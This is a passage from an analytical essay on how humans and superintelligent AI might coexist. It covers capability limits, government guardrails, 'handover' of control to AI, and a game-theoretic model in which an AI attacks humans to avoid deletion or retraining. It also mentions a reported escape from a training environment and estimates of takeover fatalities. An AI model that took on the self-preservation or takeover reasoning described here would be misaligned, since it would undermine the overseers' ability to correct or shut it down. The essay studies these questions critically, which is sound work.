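Here N is the number of words (more precisely, word fragments) in a test passage, and p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gave every correct word a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8. A model that was always certain and right would score 1, so lower is better. OpenAI calls this its "closest approximation of model IQ". The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

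Anyone with access to a model can calculate its perplexity, but perplexity is a poor basis for a limit "relative to people". Language models have been better than humans at guessing the next word for years, including many that were useless at most jobs, so no point on the scale marks human ability. A limit on perplexity alone would also miss large gains in capability that a company can get without improving a model's predictions of ordinary text, by training it through trial and error on hard tasks or by running thousands of copies together.

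Constantin notes that the statement leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it and what would happen if one broke it. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since requiring proof of safeguards would be a real restriction if someone enforced it. But the word "evolving" needs watching, because Altman and Brockman would let the limits loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. If human abilities include what people can do with AI's help, every better model would raise the limit on the next one.

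### Agreement between governments

On the same day, 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants elected governments to shape AI's future. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
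- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI is a force for good, built for uses such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes that the G20 group of large economies will adopt these as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency. He suggested to a parliamentary committee that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies, according to the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

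Burnham's speech drew on a letter from the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. In the passages he read out, the directors say they believe, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also say that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that they see no reliable evidence the techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports.

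So the first guardrail requires something that the government's own specialists can't promise. Better reporting and inspection would help people discover that a system was beyond their control, but somebody would then have to stop the company from building or using it. The G20 is a sensible place to seek agreement because it includes both the United States and China, but its declarations aren't legally binding, so it can't stop the company.

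Burnham acknowledged that the world can't wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027. Lifland and colleagues think AI able to replace the best AI researchers will probably arrive that year. Byrne asked whether the companies would go along with the principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that people at some of the companies had said governments needed to intervene.

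### The objection that there is no plan

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that any of this amounts to a plan ("The Plan is No Plan"). "Handoverism" is the critics' word for planning to let AI take charge. Mowshowitz opposes it, and thinks most AI companies and their leaders know it is a bad and deeply unpopular solution. But he thinks the alternatives people propose are either worse or "severely unstable", meaning they would soon fall apart. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence.

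Competition is the most likely reason such arrangements would fail. Suppose two banks use equally good AI to approve loans, but only one has a person review each decision. Its customers wait a day for an answer, while its rival's wait a second. If the reviewer rarely changes a decision, shareholders will question the expense. Each bank does better by dropping the review, even if both would prefer that every bank kept it. Generals and ministers would face the same pressure, with more at stake. An OpenAI employee known as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI whatever their original goals, because those that embrace it succeed.

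The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, had already sketched an answer on X. He accepts that some AI systems will be misaligned. In his sketch, people would use AI to monitor and control other AI, and would keep the aligned systems ahead of the misaligned ones. The aligned systems could then stop the misaligned ones from becoming powerful enough to endanger the world. He made a related argument in 2025, in the discussion under his essay *Six thoughts on AI safety*, where he wrote that people would always need some ability to detect bad behaviour if a small fraction of AIs were misaligned.

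This meets part of the objection. People would not need to make every AI safe, and they could use the growing power of AI to police AI rather than try to keep up unaided. But Barak thinks that on the current path the plan will fail and humans will quickly lose control. Mowshowitz, who calls the post excellent, points out that the plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

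A hypothetical example shows why the speed of AI progress matters so much. Suppose misaligned systems reach any given level of ability six months after aligned ones, and preparing the world's defences against that level takes two years because hospitals and power companies have to replace old equipment. Dangerous systems would then arrive 18 months before the defences were ready. If progress ran at a quarter of the speed, the aligned systems' lead would grow from six months to two years, and the defences would be ready just in time.

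Barak's sketch also doesn't explain how people would control the aligned AIs that protect them from misaligned ones. Altman and Brockman's argument applies here, since AIs far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. Barak's scheme therefore does more to prevent extinction than to preserve human authorship, unless the cap also keeps the aligned AIs understandable to humans. Experiments can partly show how well weaker minds can supervise stronger ones, and a later section covers the results.

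Mowshowitz is right that nobody has shown how to make these arrangements last. But his own alternative, refusing to build superintelligence, has much the same weakness, because it is also a cap that would give an advantage to anyone who broke it. Inspectors might still find one fixed line easier to enforce than a series of limits that companies keep negotiating upwards. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. If they mean it, they disagree with Mowshowitz mainly about whether anyone will find a safe way to build it.

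### Commercial interests

Two of the four statements come from companies that sell AI, and a third comes from an OpenAI executive. Suleyman's essay ends by inviting readers to apply to join Microsoft's superintelligence team, and the "perfect and cheap" companion it describes would be a product. O'Shei accuses Altman of praising human agency while OpenAI encourages people to use its products as much as possible.

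OpenAI could also gain a competitive advantage from a shared limit on capability, even if Altman and Brockman believe what they wrote. Such a limit would bind the leading company first, and many people in the industry think Anthropic has the most advanced models, according to an Axios report that Mowshowitz quotes. TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* reports that people took Altman's recent remarks on human control as a reference to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei has denied favouring a handover, though Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, is unconvinced.

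What a company gives up is better evidence of its sincerity. Constantin reports OpenAI's account that it stopped work on its strongest models for a time in September because an AI agent had broken out of its closed training environment. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", which counts in its favour. But the pause followed an accident, and OpenAI itself decided when to stop and restart. A pause would be far more convincing if a rule enforced by someone else had required it before anything went wrong.

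## Coexistence under a trusted superintelligence

Some people who work on AI think that humans will fail to keep the final say, or would be better off without it. These people would rather give it to a superintelligence that they had good reason to trust. Humans might live very well after that, but they would no longer be in charge.

The best-known defence of the idea is "Against Against Handover", which Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, published on the blog Astral Codex Ten in October 2026. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that Alexander separates two views that critics tend to lump together. Successionists think AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth even if it violates human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes this. Handoverists put human interests first, but think that putting aligned AIs in control might serve those interests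 best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible.

Handoverists in this sense support AI rule as a means to human wellbeing. If an AI ruler made people miserable, they would have to call the handover a failure, though a successionist might not mind. So it is fair to judge the proposal by whether it would be good for people.

### From Kemalist AI to God

Alexander describes five versions, which Parekh lists in order as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first four names come from politics, and each suggests a different way to divide decisions between people and machines.

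"Kemalist" refers to Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic. For decades after his death the army regarded itself as the guardian of his secular state. It removed elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and each time returned power to civilians a few years later. An AI in that role would let people hold elections and pass laws, and would step in only when it judged that they were about to wreck the system. Humans would decide nearly everything, except what counted as an emergency. That exception can matter a great deal, since the officers who took power in 1960 had the prime minister they deposed tried and hanged. (The name could also point to Atatürk himself, who ran a one-party state while he modernised the country. The AI would then rule first and let people govern later.)

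President Claude, named after Anthropic's AI, would put a machine at the head of a government. Presidents usually work within limits: a legislature passes the budget, courts can overrule them, and their terms end. If those limits survived, people would still choose their president and could choose a human next time.

A Parliament of Angels would also hand lawmaking to an assembly of AIs. The name recalls James Madison's remark that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. An assembly could represent groups who want different things, which a single president can't easily do. People might still decide which AI spoke for them and what it should ask for, but they would no longer vote on laws, either directly or through human representatives.

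"Night watchman" is an old name for a minimal state that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. A superintelligence in this role would stop wars and murders and leave the rest to humans, so one town could live by strict religious rules while another allowed gambling. Tegmark's gatekeeper would do even less, only blocking rival superintelligences.

In the last version, people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo thinks Alexander favours this version, and quotes him as writing that he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Humans would decide whether the AI was aligned and whether to give it that instruction. After that, they would decide only what it left to them, which might be a great deal or nothing.

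If the names mean what they seem to, the list isn't ordered from most human choice to least. People under a Night Watchman might make more decisions about their own lives than people under President Claude, but they couldn't remove it from power, as voters could with President Claude.

### The state as a service

The claim that aligned AIs in control might serve people best is easiest to defend if a state only provides services, because machines can take those over. People want a state for its police, courts, sewers, pensions and armies. Few care whether a clerk or a program works out their pension, as long as the right amount arrives on time. If machines could supply all of this better than officials and politicians do, keeping humans in charge would mean accepting more crime and worse hospitals just so people could hold the jobs.

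In *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) attributes similar reasoning to Dario Amodei and others. By this reasoning, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

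The argument has some force. Billions of people already live under governments they can't vote out, and a competent, kind AI would give them better services without taking away any power they now have. Democracies also hand important decisions to people voters can't remove, such as judges and central bankers.

The comparison with cars is weaker than it looks, because a passenger still tells the car where to go, and "better" driving has a fairly clear meaning, which is fewer crashes per mile. A government also has to decide what goals to pursue. Suppose a city can afford either a children's hospital or flood defences that would mostly protect elderly residents. An AI might forecast exactly how many lives each would save, but people could accept the forecast and still disagree about whether to favour the young. The AI could survey the residents, but someone would still have to decide how much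 each answer should count.

### When citizens can't dismiss the provider

People usually put up with a powerful service provider because they can get rid of it. Customers can switch banks and voters can change governments, and the threat keeps the provider honest even when nobody acts on it. The same is true of central bankers. A finance minister may be unable to overrule an interest rate decision, but the legislature that granted the bank its independence can change the law and take it back.

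President Claude would pass this test as long as elections continued and losing incumbents left office. Kemalist AI might pass for years, but it would fail if voters tried to abolish it and it treated that as an emergency that justified overruling them. A Night Watchman would have to fail the test to do its job, because if people could switch it off, so could anyone planning a war. A God would also fail, unless it chose to let people overrule it.

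After a handover, people's power to dismiss the AI would depend on its goodwill. A defender of handover can reply that a truly benevolent AI would step down if people asked. Perhaps it would, but that would not help people remove a bad ruler, which they would have more reason to do.

The other reply is that nobody needs to dismiss a ruler whose alignment they have already checked. That check would then have to replace every later election. Voters who misjudge a candidate can usually choose again in four or five years, but a mistake in checking a superintelligence would be permanent. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish an AI's benevolence in the first place.

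Even a legal right to dismiss an AI could become useless. After thirty years with Claude as president, there might be nobody left who knows how to prepare a national budget or command an army. To keep the right usable, the country would have to continue training officials and let them govern some of the time. That would sacrifice some of the efficiency it appointed the AI to provide.

The service argument supports automating many public services, including some very important ones, as long as people can take back control of them. It gives no reason to give up that power. People who favour giving it up need a different argument, and the usual one is that human control would turn out worse.

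### When the gamble would pay

The AI lab employee whom Teslo met said that rule by a machine was not his "preferred outcome", but that it was much better than what he feared most, "which is that we might all die".

A little arithmetic shows what this argument depends on. Let the value of humans staying safely in charge be 1, and let extinction or rule by a hostile AI be 0. Let G be the value of rule by an AI that really is aligned, p the chance that the AI people have decided to trust deserves it, and q the chance that humans who try to keep control succeed. A handover is then the better bet when:

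p·G > q, or p > q/G

Suppose life under an aligned AI would be 25% better than life under human government, so that G is 1.25. Someone who thinks humans have a 90% chance of keeping control (q = 0.9) should hand over control only if they are more than 72% sure that the AI is aligned. Someone who puts q at 50% needs to be only more than 40% sure. These two people could agree on how likely the AI is to be aligned and still disagree about the handover, because one thinks humans are much less likely to keep control. Mowshowitz's complaint that nobody has a stable plan for human control is a reason to think q is low.

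People who value self-government highly would also choose a lower G. If losing self-government made a good AI's rule only half as valuable as safe human rule, no amount of confidence in the AI would be enough at q = 50%.

The formula ignores timing. Waiting is usually better, because people can postpone a handover but can't undo one. Suppose five years of research would raise p from 70% to 95%, and each year of waiting carried a 2% risk of disaster. The chance of ending up with a trustworthy ruler would rise from 70% to about 86%. If the yearly risk were 10%, the chance would fall to about 56%, and waiting would be a mistake. Handoverists who want to act soon need to believe that the years of waiting would be very dangerous.

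### What the ruler would have to want

"Fully aligned" doesn't specify what the AI should be aligned with. If it did whatever people asked for at the time, it would carry out even their mistaken requests with superhuman skill. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious target called coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, the AI would work out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we want to be, and it would act where people's wishes agree.

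An AI ruler with this aim would have to keep revising its idea of what people want. Nobody in 1500 could have asked for antibiotics, and people today are presumably just as ignorant of what they might want from the future. The ruler would also have to take everyone into account, including people whose work the economy no longer needed. And it would have to avoid coming to hold power for its own sake, which is a danger because power helps with almost any goal, so even a well-meaning ruler has a reason to gather more of it. Nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that reliably does all of this.

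The target may also conflict with handover itself. If most people would still want to run their own affairs after long reflection, an AI faithful to their wishes would give the power back. It might keep just enough to prevent a catastrophe, making it something like the Night Watchman rather than God. Alexander could accept this, since his proposal lets the AI choose. But people would rely on the AI to discover that they wanted their freedom, and could not make it return power if it got the answer wrong.

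In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), the writer Jack Despain Zhou argues that humans have no single wish for an AI to find. He describes every person, group and AI as "a coalition of wills wrestling for control". In his view, no settlement lets all of them win, so a permanent peace would leave some as permanent losers, who would be right to reject their disempowerment. He concludes that nobody could trust any single force with authority over all of them.

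I think Zhou's best point is the one about permanent losers. People who lose an election generally accept the result because they can win the next one. An AI might give the losing side more money and better hospitals than it would have had in power, but it couldn't offer them a chance to win the next election without risking its own rule. This objection is strongest against God, which would have to settle every dispute, and weaker against a Parliament of Angels, which could keep disputes open, with AIs speaking for each side.

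His claim that perfect alignment is impossible proves less. Many human governments are tolerable even though they too are full of conflicting motives. A handoverist needs only an AI that is reliably better than the alternative, not a perfectly aligned one.

Zhou's worries begin with people letting AI write for them. He describes going to a talk he had wanted to hear and finding the slides full of words that Claude had obviously written. He also gets pitches and articles in the same voice from serious people at serious institutions. Nobody ordered them to write alike, so the example shows how people can let one system speak for them without anyone proposing it, though it is weak evidence about who will govern.

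### Consent

Zhou also writes, "I do not consent". Teslo raises consent as a general objection in her essay. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean under an AI ruler, or when most of humanity would agree to have one.

No government has everyone's consent. Most people were born under their country's constitution and never agreed to it, but they can campaign to amend it or move to another country. A worldwide handover of power to a superintelligence would leave them nowhere outside its rule to move to and, in its stronger forms, no way to change the arrangement.

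If the whole world held a referendum and 80% voted to be ruled permanently by a superintelligence, it would have a better mandate than most governments. But the vote would also bind the other 20% and everyone born afterwards. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that the principle of freedom can't allow people to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that was the reason for respecting their choices. Voting to give up the vote has the same problem, even if the new ruler is kind. Repeating the referendum every ten years would solve most of the problem, but only if the AI had to give up power when it lost.

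Teslo has another complaint, which better voting rules wouldn't address. She says there is hardly any satisfying answer to how people would stay useful to one another once machines did the work, and the promised utopia looks much closer to a dystopia to her. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, she adds that AI reverses Silicon Valley's founding myth, because for the first time the stated goal of technology is to reduce human agency. That fits the people she describes who look forward to a handover, but not the industry as a whole, since OpenAI's leaders say the opposite.

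Handover could also be harder than either side assumes. Parekh expects billions of AIs working for eight billion people. If he is right, humanity may have no single machine to hand control to.

### How many people want a handover

Parekh reports that Teslo estimates 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the big labs holds some version of handoverism, with a higher share among people in core roles inside the labs. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote the essay, and she based her estimate on conversations, in which people with startling opinions are easier to remember.

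"Some version" also covers very different attitudes. Parekh notes that some of the people she describes welcome a benevolent superintelligence, while others are resigned to one as a way to avoid something worse. Dean Ball of OpenAI described the same mixture to Axios, calling the view "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles and adding, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." Yet Williams repeats Teslo's figure as the share of the community that *supports* handover. Someone can expect a handover without supporting it, and the lab employee Teslo quotes would count towards Teslo's figure but perhaps not towards the share of supporters.

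Williams's claim that the idea is extremely unpopular with the public is probably better supported. That unpopularity gives people who hold the idea a reason to keep quiet, and gives rivals a reason to accuse each other of holding it.

### The quarrel over Anthropic

The accusation became public on 25 November 2026, when Axios published Mills's report. Mills wrote that it was common at Anthropic to think that people should give superintelligent AI some of their power to make decisions. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions told Mills that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority rather than fight to keep control. "Some employees" does not indicate how many held this view. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

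Mills also cited an old Anthropic slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz, who dates the slide to 2023, doubts that it received full corporate approval and notes that the words weren't Amodei's.

Rival executives had already opposed handing society over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a *New York Times* conference that month.

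Amodei answered the same day. He denied wanting people to surrender their free will and wrote that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. Castro reports that Amodei compared the question to the old argument over autocracy, saying that even if a single authority decided faster, that would not justify giving up self-government. Amodei thus rejects the service argument, at least in matters of government.

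According to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei replies that he opposes letting AI govern people but thinks it is often clearly desirable to let it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He would slow or stop some automation, for example if it threatened severe job losses or let AI build more powerful AI without enough human supervision.

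The first Axios report collected several of his earlier remarks, and they don't all fall on the same side of his line.

| What Amodei said | When | Task or government? |
|---|---|---|
| In "life-critical, safety-critical cases" society will want to turn decisions over to AI | February 2026 | Mostly tasks |
| Democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first | February 2026 | A task, but one close to the core of state power |
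| AI systems could lead research projects and give orders to humans | November 2024 | Managing people, within a laboratory |
| In one possible economy, AI systems would distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in humans | 2024 | Government, in all but name |

Mills also quotes him as expecting "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", including some where AI would make better decisions than people, so he is not a convinced handoverist.

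Amodei's distinction is hard to apply to government because governing consists largely of tasks. A tax office checks returns, picks which ones to audit, estimates what a new rate would raise and drafts the rules. A government could automate each of these on its merits, and the minister who signed the result might then understand very little of it. AI would be doing most of the governing without anyone having decided to hand over the government. The distinction works better if it also requires that people still set the aim of each task and can take the task back. A recalled car meets that condition easily, but an economy in which AI systems decide what to reward in humans might not.

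Williams doesn't believe the denial, arguing that handover is "a reasonable inference" from Amodei's writing and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Parekh gives the example of co-founder Tom Brown, who said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". Mowshowitz, who opposes handover, finds that the denial matches Amodei's consistent public record. He calls the original Axios framing uncharitable because everyone who uses an AI agent already lets it make some decisions. He also reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024, has disavowed the "silent consensus" that Ball described.

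I side with Mowshowitz about Amodei's public statements. The passage about distributing resources is the best evidence for Williams, but Amodei offered it as one possibility and added that the AI's judgements could derive from human values. The company's views are much harder to judge. Mills reported on the views of some employees, and Amodei answered for himself, so both could be right. Axios told *Newsweek* that it stands by its reporting.

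Amodei also accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they praise human control while building much the same products. The criticism has some merit, since OpenAI and Meta sell AI that does more and more work on its own. Five days later, OpenAI published its proposal for limits on capability, which went further than praising human control.

In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely raises an objection that applies to all of these companies. He argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build such a technology, and that no public has had that choice. He cites Amodei, who suggested in February that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, the document meant to be its moral blueprint, but said he wouldn't do it now because legislatures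 are so slow. In September Amodei was open to joint oversight by a group of democracies, and said that this would be "the work of years". Amodei has also written that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2027.

The lack of a ban on superintelligence is weak evidence that the public consents to it, especially when the technology develops faster than legislatures act. The companies could answer that elected governments are free to ban it, and that nobody voted on electricity either. But if Amodei's dates are right, voters might get a say on who governs a superintelligence only after someone has built one.

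## Coexistence as a bargain between independent parties

Under the two arrangements described so far, either humans or a superintelligence they trust is in charge. Under a third, the two would remain independent and deal with each other because both gain, much as two countries can trade without either governing the other. Its main attraction is that nobody would have to align the AI first, since trade can work between parties who don't care about each other, as it does every day between strangers.

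The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein work out the idea in some detail in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. They mainly have in mind AIs of roughly human ability, possibly well above or below it, that want things humans don't want. The argument depends only on how these AIs behave, not on whether they are conscious.

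### Why each side would strike first

The law today treats an AI system as its owner's property. The owner is entitled to all of its time, so an AI with its own aims has no free time to pursue them. A company will also want to replace a system that shares 40% of its goals as soon as it can build one that shares 80%. The old system can't pursue its own goals once the company deletes or retrains it, so it has a reason to resist. If it did, the police and perhaps the army would side with the company, which gives the AI a reason to see humans in general as a threat.

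Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game in which each side can attack or ignore the other. Attacking means permanently disabling the other side, because anything less would invite a counterattack. For humans, shutting an AI down or retraining it counts as an attack. Each cell gives the AI's payoff first and the humans' second.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
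| **AI ignores** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and so do the humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000 by ignoring each other.

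The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. But the order depends on debatable assumptions, especially that attacking is much better than being attacked. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, since it already expects humans to shut it down. A legal right not to be deleted looks more promising. Suppose this right gave an obedient AI 1,500 and left the humans exploiting it with 3,500. The AI would then rather obey than fight, and humans would rather exploit it than leave it alone. But this works only if there is enough to share. If a one-sided attack left the winner with 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans couldn't give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000 for themselves. They would also be tempted to take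 the right back later, because they lose whatever the AI gains from it.

### What contracts change

Humans and AIs can't simply sign a contract not to attack each other, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. But they can make small deals. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own projects, and if either side cheated, the other could sue.

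In the model, each small deal gives each side a payoff of 3, while a successful attack gives the attacker 5,000. But an attack happens only once and trade can continue, so after 1,667 deals each side has gained 5,001, more than a successful attack would have given it.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

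Each side now does best to trade if it expects the other to trade, but still does best to attack if it expects an attack. Peace therefore depends on what each side expects of the other, and it requires more trust when trade is worth less. If trade is worth 10,000 to each side, the AI should trade unless it thinks humans are more than 83% likely to attack. If trade is worth only 5,001, the AI does better to attack even if it thinks the chance of a human attack is just 0.1%. This is one reason Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights early, while humans could still exploit AIs safely. Giving up the profit from doing so would be a way for humans to show that they meant to keep the peace.

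The model does not account for people, and perhaps AIs, valuing a payment today more than the same payment in fifty years. If they discount future payments steeply enough, no number of deals is enough, so Salib and Goldstein are wrong to write that allowing for this would in general just mean that more deals were needed. If each deal is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/d in total, which is more than 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. With one deal a day, that limit is a discount of about 20% a year, which many traders could meet, but with one a month it is about 0.7% a year, which few could. Peace therefore requires a lot of trade fairly soon, compared with what each side could seize. The billions of contracts envisaged in the proposal might provide that.

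The trade also must not have a known end date. If both sides knew that human work would become worthless in 2040, the AI would do best to attack shortly before then. Humans would anticipate this and do best to attack a little earlier. The same reasoning would apply to each earlier date, so the peace could break down immediately.

There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite a study which found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. All of these examples also involve humans, who can't copy themselves or do without everyone else's work. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a follow-up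 to the proposal, notes that there is still almost no formal modelling of how humans and human-level AI would deal with each other.

### When human work would still sell

This kind of peace lasts only while humans have something to sell. Machines may eventually do every job better than people, but that alone wouldn't end the trade. The economist David Ricardo showed two centuries ago that buying from someone who is worse at everything can be worthwhile, as long as they are less bad at some things than at others. Economists call this comparative advantage.

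Suppose an AI with a fixed supply of chips can use them either for research or to control a robot that repairs its servers.

| | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Research in an hour | 100 units | 1 unit |
| Repairs in an hour | 20 | 4 |
| Research given up for each repair | 5 units | 0.25 units |

The AI is a hundred times better than a human at research and five times better at repairing servers. Even so, repairing four servers itself would take time in which it could produce 20 units of research. Suppose it instead gives a human two units for each repair. In an hour, the human repairs four servers and receives eight units, whereas an hour of the human's own research would have produced one. The AI gives up eight units instead of 20, so it is 12 units better off and the human is seven better off.

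The AI hires the human because its own time is scarce. Now suppose it can run as many copies of itself as it likes, for $1 an hour each in chips and electricity. A copy does 20 repairs an hour, so nobody will pay a human more than five cents per repair. A human who does four repairs an hour earns $2 in a ten-hour day. If food and shelter cost $10 a day, the human can't live on that, even though every repair is still a voluntary deal that leaves both sides a little better off.

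The human's pay has gone up, though, if we measure it in the research it can buy. Each copy can also produce 100 units of research an hour, so a unit now costs a cent, and a day's wages buy 200 units instead of 80. The human could afford many vaccine designs but would still starve, because growing food takes land, water and energy, and the AIs would be bidding for those too.

Ricardo's theorem shows that if two parties keep what they own and differ in their relative costs, both can gain by trading at some price. It doesn't show that the weaker party will earn enough to live on, or that the stronger one couldn't gain more by taking the weaker one's land. Horses could still pull things after the car arrived, but it often wasn't worth feeding them. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about three million in 1960.

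Salib and Goldstein accept these limits. In their account, people stay employable only if the resource AIs are short of is one people don't need. People can live without computer chips, so an AI with plenty of energy but too few chips might pay humans very well for work that would otherwise tie up its processors. An AI that was short of energy would do better to seize power stations and "let humans starve in the dark". They suggest that a powerful AI might end its energy shortage by building fusion reactors, which would make chips the scarce resource again. But AIs can also build chip factories, and the longer they keep building, the more likely they seem to run short of something people also need, such as land or a cool enough planet.

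### A little sunlight

Optimists often answer that space is full of energy and materials, so a superintelligence could leave Earth alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, starts from the same fact and reaches the opposite conclusion. Sunlight spreads out over a sphere, and the Earth, with radius r and at distance d from the Sun, catches only what falls on its disc:

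πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would lose that share of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. The French billionaire Bernard Arnault would lose the same share of a $170 billion fortune by giving away $77. He could easily afford to send $77 to any stranger who asked, but strangers can't count on getting it. They also can't earn it by selling him a biscuit if he can buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, humans could trade for their sunlight only if they could do more with it, by the superintelligence's standards, than the superintelligence could.

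The argument depends on at least one superintelligence wanting all the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects this because companies train AI to be tenacious, and an easygoing system would be less profitable. He cites OpenAI's o1 model, which took a security test where the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a way to start the program and make it print the answer. This is good evidence that training produces persistence on a set task, but weaker evidence that an AI would keep wanting more energy without limit.

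The main objection concerns the difference between caring nothing for humans and caring very little. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader pointed out that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, which is less than a thousandth of his fortune but over a million times the share the Earth would need. The writer gwern replied that Arnault chooses his own causes, and that a superintelligence would have countless possible causes besides humans. Another reader thought humans had a special claim because they made AI possible.

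Keeping people alive may take even fewer resources. Yudkowsky himself calculates that eight billion human bodies, at about 100 watts each, run on 800 gigawatts, or around 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that sparing humans would probably slow the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and deprive them of well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. It gives a chance of about 70% that AIs would care about people at least slightly and that this would be enough to keep industry from killing them.

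AIs that cared slightly about humans might still kill many of them, either in order to take over or because they were racing each other and could not risk even a short delay. Allowing for these possibilities, Redwood Research guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of humanity on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. These are rough personal estimates. One reader thought it no more than 10 to 15% likely that AIs would care even a little.

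Yudkowsky is right that a superintelligence would not have a reason to spare humans just because doing so took few resources. As the critics correctly point out, though, very little concern for humans would be enough to change the outcome. But humans who survived because of that slight concern would depend on the superintelligence's goodwill. They would have nothing to bargain with if, for example, it decided to keep them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans.

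### What humans could threaten

Humans might also survive because AIs would lose a lot by fighting them. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who took part in the LessWrong discussion, objected that people resist when someone tries to kill them, and that the essay never shows why violence would be better for AIs than trade. Another participant answered that a superintelligence would invent weapons that made violence the better option.

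In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war between humans and an AI would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each could therefore expect 40% from fighting, and both would prefer any peaceful split that gave them more. If the AI instead had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, it could expect about 98% from fighting, so it would leave humans at most 2%. A superintelligence could therefore still gain from making a deal with much weaker humans. Even their small share could be large, since 2% of the Sun's output is over 40 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

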